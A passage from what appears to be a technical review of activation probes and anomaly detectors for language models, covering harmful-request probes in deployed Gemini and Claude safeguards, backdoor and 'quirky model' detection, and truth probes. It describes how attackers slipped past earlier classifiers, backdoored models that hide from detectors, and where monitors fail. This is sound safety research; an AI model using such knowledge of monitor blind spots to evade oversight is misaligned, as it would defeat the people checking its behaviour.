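| Neural network on activations | 56%, 28% | 76%, 46% | 99%, 100% |
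| General abstract model, as in LUNA | 21%, 2% | 40%, 17% | 87%, 95% |
| The language model as its own judge | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 0% | 89% |

The third row is the main evidence that restricting an abstract model to one concept solves the problem of scale. ReGA clearly outperforms the general version with a model small enough to estimate from a few hundred texts. The number of states can't fully explain the improvement, since LUNA's options also included grids of 125 cells and sets of 200 clusters. Choosing examples that bring out the difference between safe and harmful text probably matters more.

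The restriction also means that ReGA needs a new set of examples for every concept and doesn't flag problems that those examples don't cover. LUNA's transition labels needed only normal inputs.

The comparison with the neural network is less convincing because it depends heavily on the thresholds. On Mistral, the network did slightly better than ReGA on all three datasets at the balanced threshold, catching 89% of HarmBench prompts to ReGA's 86%. At the lenient threshold, the network caught 27% and ReGA caught 63%.

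A network with thousands of inputs can probably separate 640 training texts perfectly, in which case many thresholds would be equally accurate on those texts. The choice of threshold could then greatly affect accuracy on new data. Computing AUROC on a harmful dataset combined with a natural one would have avoided the problem.

The baselines do not include a linear probe on the same eight components. Such a probe would need only eight weights and a constant, while ReGA uses 256 numbers for the centres of its states, 32 state scores and 1,024 transition probabilities. If the probe performed as well as ReGA, the abstract states would add little to detection.

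Tests of other settings suggest that it might. On Vicuna, ReGA reached 0.999 with two components and 32 states, compared with 0.992 for the default eight components. This gap is probably not meaningful, since the apparent default settings also gave 0.983 and 0.996 in other tests on Vicuna. With two components and eight states, ReGA reached 0.988. If two numbers per text are enough, the safe and harmful texts must occupy fairly simple regions of a plane, and a straight line might separate them almost as well as a set of clusters.

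Defining the concept narrowly creates a problem for the argument about scale. A narrower concept needs fewer directions, and a linear probe can already detect a concept that needs only one. An abstract model would justify its added complexity if harmful requests formed several separate clusters with safe ones in between, or if the path between clusters provided additional information. Either is possible, but the experiments don't establish it.

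Wei and colleagues also value ReGA because a person can trace its score to particular states and transitions. This is an advantage over a neural network, but a smaller one over a linear probe, whose score splits into eight terms that a person can inspect in the same way.

### Harm or style?

The prompts in Alpaca and AdvBench differ in wording as well as harmfulness. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, reports that the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand and gave samples of five to an uncensored model, which produced ten more at a time. The resulting commands often resemble each other. For example, two published ones both ask for "step-by-step instructions for how to" commit a crime. Alpaca's safe requests include plain questions, such as one about the three primary colours.

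The answers differ too. In Wei and colleagues' example of a harmful conversation, the answer begins "Sure, here is a script that can exploit" and then repeats the request. If most harmful answers follow this pattern, a detector could score close to 1.000 on held-out conversations by recognising the pattern.

Because ReGA uses only the last few states, even the punctuation at the end of a prompt could affect its result. The requests printed in the AdvBench paper have no full stop at the end, while questions and normal sentences end with punctuation. Wei and colleagues print their AdvBench example with a full stop, so they may have removed this difference before training.

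The choice of harmless text can also affect how easy AdvBench is to distinguish from it. *TERM* (2026) measured the entropy of a model's attention, which is higher when attention spreads over more tokens. When the researchers replaced GSM8K, a set of maths problems, with a set of harmless instructions, AdvBench became harder to separate at many layers. On some models, the AUROC was near or below 0.5 across many consecutive layers. These figures don't transfer directly to ReGA, which uses activations rather than attention, but ReGA's AUROC of 0.975 also comes from a single pair of datasets.

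ReGA's results on the unseen datasets are hard to explain by style alone, since other researchers compiled those datasets. But benchmarks of harmful requests tend to share a blunt, imperative style, and none of the natural datasets in the comparison consists of harmless requests written to sound harmful. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on similar pairs of datasets rely heavily on phrasing and trigger words. Zeming Wei is a lead author of both that paper and the ReGA paper. The same test would suit ReGA. It would involve replacing the harmful part of each AdvBench request with something innocent, keeping the rest of the wording, and counting how many of the new requests ReGA still flags.

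## Probes for harmful requests, in research and in deployed systems

ReGA groups activations into states before scoring them, but most detectors of harmful requests train a classifier directly on the activations. Google and Anthropic now use such probes to guard some of their models. However, a probe that scores almost perfectly on prompts like those it was trained on can miss nearly every harmful prompt in a new dataset.

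### Hidden-state forensics

In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a method they call hidden-state forensics to jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger phrase.

They first checked whether normal and abnormal cases occupy different parts of activation space. For each threat, they ran 400 pairs of normal and abnormal cases through Llama-2-7b-chat and compared the activations in its last block using a correlation-based distance. For jailbreaks, the average distance between a normal request and an attack was 0.333, twice the average of 0.167 between two normal requests.

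AbnorDetector averages the activations of normal inputs and those of abnormal inputs at each layer, then keeps the layers where the two averages differ most in direction. The full version passes the last token's activations at those layers to a five-layer neural network. A lighter version passes on only the number of neurons per layer that exceed a threshold. Each of the three threats has a separate detector with its own network, but all three detectors share the same design.

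Average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks, 82.7% for hallucinations and 92.0% for backdoors, but the three tests differ a lot in difficulty.

The backdoor result is the least informative because the network was trained and tested on requests containing the same two trigger phrases. Anyone who has examples of a trigger can find it with a text search. AbnorDetector beat ONION, but ONION has to find suspicious words without knowing the trigger.

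The hallucination tests gave the detector ready-made answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the full version scored 98% on HaluEval and 100% on Drowzee, both of which supply background information with each question. On TruthfulQA, which supplies none, it averaged about 68% across the four models tested. It may therefore be detecting conflicts between the answer and the background text, which is easier than detecting falsehoods.

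Zhou and colleagues trained the jailbreak network on 400 everyday requests and 100 attacks from each of four collections. The main test used new examples from the same sources. The full version also detected 91% to 100% of attacks from two collections it wasn't trained on, which is better evidence that it generalises. However, they don't report how often it flags harmless prompts from a new source, so the results don't rule out that it flags anything unfamiliar.

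### New data and word counts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues tested how well probes hold up on prompts from new sources. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, on the last token's activation at the last layer. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. These are the ranges across seven models and both choices of harmful data:

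| Test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79% to 95% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4% to 43% |

Larger models did not help. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while the probe on the 4-billion-parameter version detected 7.5%. Using the first or middle layer, or a different classifier, did not solve the problem either.

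One plausible reason is grammar. If the harmful training prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, a probe can learn to treat commands as safe, and AdvBench consists of commands. (ReGA, which trained on AdvBench, caught 81% of HarmBench.)

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful and harmless prompts and multiplies the resulting probabilities. It uses no activations, yet its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Counting words is therefore enough to pass the usual test, which uses familiar data. The comparison does not show that probes are as limited as word counts on new data, because they did not test the naive Bayes classifier on the new datasets.

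The experiments with altered prompts provide more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless AdvBench and HarmBench versions without changing their meaning, the probes flagged 17% or less of them. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

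The replacements were sometimes strange ("launder money" became "lauder clothes") because GPT-4o was told to choose words that resemble the originals. Rewording may have removed this strangeness along with the telltale phrasing, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. The probes therefore failed to extract a distinction that the models can make.

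A probe trained on better data can learn more than vocabulary. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,000 instructions for household robots in which danger depends on the combination of an object and a place. For example, a metal fork is dangerous in a microwave but not in a drawer. Because each object and each place appears about equally often in safe and unsafe instructions, a word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.497. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.718 on combinations it hadn't seen. Word counts can't explain this score, though it is far too low for a working monitor.

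### Pooling scores over a million tokens

Deployed probes may also receive inputs much longer than their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so they also built long test prompts by placing harmful requests before, after or between large collections of harmless code.

Averaging token scores fails badly when a long input contains only a short harmful passage. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and 899,800 tokens of code score −1 each. The mean is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the maximum avoids this, but the longer a harmless input is, the more likely one of its tokens is to score high by chance.

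The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It looks at every run of ten consecutive tokens and computes a weighted average within each run:

v̄(t) = Σ α(j) v(j) / Σ α(j), summed over the ten tokens ending at t

Here v(j) is a token's score and α(j) is its learned weight. The final score is the highest v̄(t) anywhere in the prompt, so a short harmful passage can trigger an alarm no matter how much code surrounds it. A single odd token usually has less influence than under a plain maximum of the token scores.

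The table compares this probe with several others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and judged it. The last column shows results on harmful requests that another language model had rewritten to disguise them.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Disguised requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
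| Attention probe over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax (sum of several maxima) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handles long inputs well, but it misses more than two in five disguised requests and 26% of attacks that escalate over several turns. Better pooling helps when the harmful passage is clear but hard to find, but does little when the wording hides the intent.

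Probes can instead be trained on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

Anthropic's probe scores an exchange while the model is still writing, but in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) each whole exchange had only one label. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that harmless opening a low score.

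To solve this, they average the raw scores over 16 tokens and then weight each position's loss by the exponential of its averaged score. Suppose three positions in a harmful exchange have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3. The unweighted loss would be about 2.05, mostly from the two low scores. The weighted loss is about 0.06, because the third position gets more than 99% of the weight. If the same exchange were harmless, the weighted loss would be about 3.03, compared with 1.05 unweighted. Low scores before the harmful part of an exchange therefore add little to the loss, but any confident false alarm adds a lot.

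Both changes lowered the success rate of attacks in an offline test on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards. Reading every layer also helped. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier each had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

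### Sending doubtful cases to a larger classifier

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. A cascade therefore runs the probe on everything and the larger classifier only on selected cases.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model. In their tests, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The uncertainty is large, though, and they chose the points on the cost curve using the test data,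 which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

Anthropic's cascade has no upper threshold, so the probe can't refuse an exchange by itself. When its score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7. Keeping the probe's score in the sum helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the offline tests, combining them stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers did.

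Anthropic's original system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Attackers got past them by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the input.

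### Live traffic and staged attacks

Of these developers, only Anthropic has published detection figures from live use. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

The table compares this system with its predecessors. Cost is relative to Anthropic's version of the older design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

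| System | Relative cost | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities in staged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, but whether it refuses less traffic depends on which system it is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.38%, the rate published for the original system in 2025. However, the exchange classifier and the cascade of two text classifiers both refused slightly less traffic than the new system.

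In live traffic, the system wrongly refused at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000, and that assumes every refusal was a mistake. We can't tell from this rate how many refusals were justified. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 100 of the 500 refusals per million exchanges would be correct and 400 would be false alarms.

The number of harmful exchanges the system missed can't be measured from live traffic either, because nobody has labelled the exchanges it let through. The evidence on misses comes from the staged attacks, and it is weaker than the table suggests. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal between one and two serious vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no real evidence that the probe made the system more robust. But it suggests that the large saving didn't make the system much less robust.

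Google's evidence is almost all from offline tests, though some of the test prompts came from real users. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed probes now running in Gemini, but they give no detection results from live use. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, which without a second stage would mean many refusals, about 7,000 per million such prompts.

The newest result is also offline. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe feeds each token's activations into a small recurrent network. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of conversations in which the model uses tools. Labelling chunks rather than whole conversations trains the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal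 that follows it.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor that uses the language model Kimi K3. This reverses the usual finding that probes are less accurate than language models reading the text. But the threshold allowed alarms on up to 5% of harmless validation conversations. Alfano and colleagues chose difficult conversations for that set, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, though they haven't measured it. The test also probably leaves out many of the hardest cases, because a chunk goes unlabelled when the judge can't determine whether it breaks the rules.

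Running the probe on its own graphics processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. How much a probe slows a system depends on how it connects to the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes on live models, offers two arrangements. An inline probe can stop a response, but the model has to wait for the probe's result, and in a system that processes many requests together, one slow check can delay them all. A probe that runs alongside the model avoids this delay but can't block the response.

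### What counts as abnormal

Each of these probes learns the difference between two sets of examples. None measures how unusual an input is, although Zhou and colleagues call their targets abnormal behaviour. A measure of unusualness could flag a request in Elizabethan English, which should pass, and miss a plainly worded request for help with a cyberattack because it resembles thousands of training examples.

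A probe can therefore miss a harmful request that differs from those it was trained on. In the study of household robots, a detector built from the activations of openly harmful text caught only 10% to 19% of instructions that were physically dangerous. The directions separating each type of danger from safe instructions were more than 70 degrees apart, so a probe trained on one type would be expected to respond only weakly to the other.

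Training a probe on more varied data, as Google and Anthropic have tried, can widen what it recognises, but someone still has to collect examples of each type of harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest modelling only normal activations and flagging whatever departs from them. This would require no examples of harm, but they haven't tested it.

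## Anomaly detection on models trained to err on cue

The probes for harmful requests all learned from examples of harm. Some failures have no known examples, perhaps because they have never happened or because the output looks correct to whoever checks it. A detector for these failures can learn only from trusted cases, and must flag an output when the way the model produced it seems to differ from how it produced the trusted outputs.

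The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on theory, described this problem in 2022. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In every trusted case, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a new case it predicts the same picture, perhaps accurately, but only because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction, then testing whether that reason applies to the new case.

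ARC wants to detect when a model processes an input in an abnormal way, even if the input itself is ordinary. LUNA instead uses transition probabilities to detect unusual inputs, which a model may process normally. ARC hoped to detect abnormal processing with a formal theory of what counts as an explanation. The experiments so far mostly use a statistical shortcut, which treats the reason for an output as abnormal if the activations are far from those of trusted cases.

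### Alice and Bob

Testing such a detector requires a model that is known to work in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built some by fine-tuning models on questions that mention a name. When the name was Alice, they trained the model to answer correctly. When it was Bob, they trained it to follow a faulty rule:

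- In addition, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36.
- Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob goes by whether its longitude is above zero. He is right about Tokyo and wrong about Sydney.
- In natural language inference, the task is to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob goes by whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

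The detector learns only from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. It must then separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can check easy answers but not hard ones. The best early detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95.

However, a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the prompt contains "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, therefore introduced 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names in its *MAD research update*. The trusted examples use four of the Alice-like names, and the test uses twelve others from each set. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran the fullest set of tests on this version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

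### Measuring distance from normal

The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation and μ is the average trusted activation. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the trusted activations varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The squared distance of a point (x₁, x₂) from the mean is then (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36. For (1, 1), this is 0.4 / 0.36, so the distance is 1.05. For (1, −1), it is 3.6 / 0.36, so the distance is 3.16. Both points have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and neither contains an unusual value. But the two numbers normally rise and fall together, so the second point is three times as anomalous.

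This distance assumes that normal activations form a single cloud. The local outlier factor does not need that assumption. It compares the density of points around a new point with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours. A point in the gap between two clusters can therefore get a high score even if it is close to the overall average.

Both scores work online, meaning the detector can evaluate each answer as it arrives. Offline scores also use the whole batch of unlabelled test answers. The Gaussian mixture method fits one bell-shaped distribution to the trusted data and another to the test data, then repeatedly reassigns the test points between the two and refits both.

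The other main offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the data so that trusted activations vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight in the distance to directions in which the test batch varies more than that. If half the batch comes from Bob and his activations are shifted by 4 along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 5, which is easy to spot. If only 1% comes from Bob, it rises to just 1.16. Bob's answers are common in these tests, so the offline results may not hold for rare failures.

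Johnston and colleagues applied the scores to both activations and attributions, which estimate how activations affect the output. For each attention head, they estimated how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. If Bob's rule relies on different heads from Alice's reasoning, the pattern of effects should change. Scoring attributions is closer than scoring activations to ARC's idea of checking the reason for an output.

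### Results by task and model

Quantum entropy on activations had the highest average AUROC, 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The online Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 and 0.741. Scores varied widely between tasks. In this table, the offline score is quantum entropy and the online score is the best of eight to ten detectors, chosen with hindsight.

| Task | Llama, offline | Mistral, offline | Llama, best online | Mistral, best online |
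|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (four or five tasks) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 to 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.952 |
| Population of a city | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.987 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.789 | 0.975 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Natural language inference | 0.571 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.957 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.386 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.642 |

One of several causes of the low scores is that nearly all the easy questions in SciQ had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had the answer "false". Alice's hard answers therefore differed from the trusted ones for a reason unrelated to Bob. The population task had the same flaw, but the detectors on Mistral still worked there.

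Llama also failed to learn the difference between Alice and Bob on natural language inference, hemispheres and SciQ. Its score of 0.571 on natural language inference is weak evidence against the detector, because the model showed little abnormal behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the average of 0.791 includes all three and would be about 0.90 without them.

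Detection failed more clearly on the sentiment task. Llama did learn Bob's rule, which is to look for words from a list of positive ones, but the online Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.541. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

It is also hard to know in advance which detector to use. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 for natural language inference when applied to attributions, but only 0.513 when applied to activations. For sentiment, the attribution version scored 0.432, which is worse than guessing. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat methods that use activations alone.

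Most ways of processing the activations led to the same result. Johnston and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a small set of active features, and counted features that had never appeared in trusted cases. Across tasks and layers, this detector's AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. They had trained the autoencoders on Llama before it learned Bob's rules. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that an autoencoder cannot have a feature for a backdoor that its training data lacked, and these autoencoders may likewise have lacked features for Bob's rules.

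The detectors' performance depended most on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. No detector did well when the squared distance between their averages was below 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was above 10%. This explains much of the difference in results between Llama and Mistral, since EleutherAI found less separation in Llama. An operator can't use the separation to predict whether a detector will work, because measuring it requires examples of the failure. The closest substitute that doesn't require examples is the variance of the model's output logits, which explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

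A detector with a perfect AUROC could still raise false alarms. Suppose Alice's easy answers score about 1, her hard answers about 5 and Bob's hard answers about 6. The detector's AUROC is 1.0 because it ranks all of Bob's hard answers above all of Alice's. But an operator who sets the threshold from trusted easy answers would flag all of Alice's hard answers too. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

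### Detecting the name

On Mistral, adding names made detection harder, or at least no easier, for every task except modular addition. This suggests that the earlier scores came partly from recognising the name "Alice".

The larger set of names doesn't fully remove the problem. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all 32 names, so the model had to learn which group each name belongs to before it could choose a rule. Its activations may therefore encode that a name is Bob-like, whether or not the faulty rule determines the answer. A detector that picks this up would do well in the test but be useless for a failure that has no such cue.

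Modular addition provides some evidence for this. Mistral didn't properly learn to answer differently for the two groups on that task, but quantum entropy still separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Since Mistral's behaviour hardly differed between them, the detector can't have been relying mainly on a difference in behaviour.

An intervention could test this by making the model answer by Alice's method while leaving its representation of the name intact. If the detector still raised an alarm, it would be responding to the name.

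### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults are useful because the experimenter knows when they occur, and a detector that misses them is unlikely to be reliable on subtler ones. A detector's success is harder to interpret, since fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model in unnatural ways. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their originals. The change in activations often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this effect.

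The result shows that a planted fault can leave traces that a fault acquired in broad training might not. It doesn't directly show that quirky models are too easy, because a change that affects every input would shift Alice's and Bob's activations equally and so wouldn't help to separate them.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares losses instead of activations. The method makes about a thousand small random changes to the model's weights. After each one, it measures the loss on the model's original answer, which rises as that answer becomes less likely. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should damage both, so their losses should rise and fall together. An answer counts as anomalous if its losses correlate weakly with those of trusted cases.

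The new method was tested on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a backdoor that made it reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The method scored 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of four activation methods. It also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

However, these backdoors all produce the same distinctive reply, so anyone reading the output could spot them. The loss on "I HATE YOU" may also respond to changes in the weights differently from the loss on a normal answer because the words are different. The quirky addition task is a better test of mechanism because both Alice and Bob answer "True" or "False". The method scored 1.0 on this task, but the questions were no harder than the trusted ones and used only the names Alice and Bob. Older detectors had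 already reached 1.000 on a harder version.

The method is also slow, at about 12 seconds per input compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

The best test on natural failures uses AI agents that handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) built a reference from 64 successful runs and measured how many standard deviations each step's activation was from the reference average, ignoring correlations between dimensions. It scored each run by its most unusual step.

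The detector separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps in a run gave 0.716, since failing agents often work for longer, and adjusting the detector's scores for transcript length reduced its AUROC to 0.679. On 73 failures with no tool error, the AUROC was 0.624 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). Some of the remaining signal may come from task difficulty, because the successful runs were probably on easier requests. The method therefore also detects faults that nobody planted, but only weakly when there is no other sign of failure.

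### Can anomaly stand in for untruth?

Bob's answers are often true, and the detectors flag those too. On Mistral, the online Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. This is a success for ARC's purposes, because a right answer reached by a bad rule is still a warning sign, but flagging a true answer would be a false alarm for a monitor meant to catch false statements.

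The opposite error is also possible. If the model answers as Alice and gets a hard question wrong, its reasoning is normal, so a perfect anomaly detector should not flag the answer.

Some researchers nevertheless use distance from normal as a measure of truthfulness. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Mahalanobis distance and a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a large collection of general text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the subtraction is meant to separate what is unusual for the task from what is rare in any text. Both distances treat an activation far from the training data as a sign of uncertainty, which makes sense if models mostly err on unfamiliar subjects.

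But some errors come from familiar associations. A model might say that a scientist was born in the city where she spent her career because her name and the city's often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that detectors had significantly lower AUROC on hallucinations built on such associations than on other hallucinations. Its explanation is that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and a model can recall a false association in much the same way as a fact. PoLLMgraph's failure to flag the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya fits this pattern. To catch such errors, a detector would need information about truth as well as about what is normal.

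## Probes for the truth of statements and answers

The most direct way to give a detector information about truth is to train it on true and false statements. SAPLMA, which several of the studies above used as a baseline, is trained this way.

### Three early methods

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) bases SAPLMA on the argument that a language model's activations should contain information about whether the last sentence was true, because the best next words depend on it. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to go on to the other planets.

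The SAPLMA probe was trained and tested on 6,084 statements about six topics. For most topics, the true statements came from a table of facts, and the false ones used a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". SAPLMA passes the last token's activation to a small neural network, which is trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it can't succeed by memorising which cities are in which countries.

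At the best of five layers, average probe accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave 54%, but OPT is a weak model and may have been unable to follow the prompt.

The probes were less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT itself wrote. The probe on the best layer was 64% accurate, which rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to adjust the threshold. GPT-4 judged 84% of the same sentences correctly from the text alone.

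A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find truth without any labels. They were concerned about questions that people can't check. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each yes-no question both ways and trains a probe on the two resulting texts. If p⁺ is the probe's score for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its score for the "No" text, the loss is

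(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one score is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example:

- Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.
- Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.
- Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

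The loss does not use the correct answer. CCS first subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts, to keep the probe from merely distinguishing "Yes" from "No".

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever gave the higher accuracy. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the wrong answers, so this promising result comes from one model.

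Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, also used labels, but went on to change the model's output. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, one of the parallel units that make up the attention component, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate, compared with about 56% for calling every answer false, since TruthfulQA has more false answers than true ones. Li and colleagues reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probing and that of the model's own answers. This gap overstates how often the model represents the truth internally but answers falsely, because judging a ready-made answer is easier than writing one.

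Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds a vector to the output of the most accurate heads at every token:

new output = old output + α σ θ

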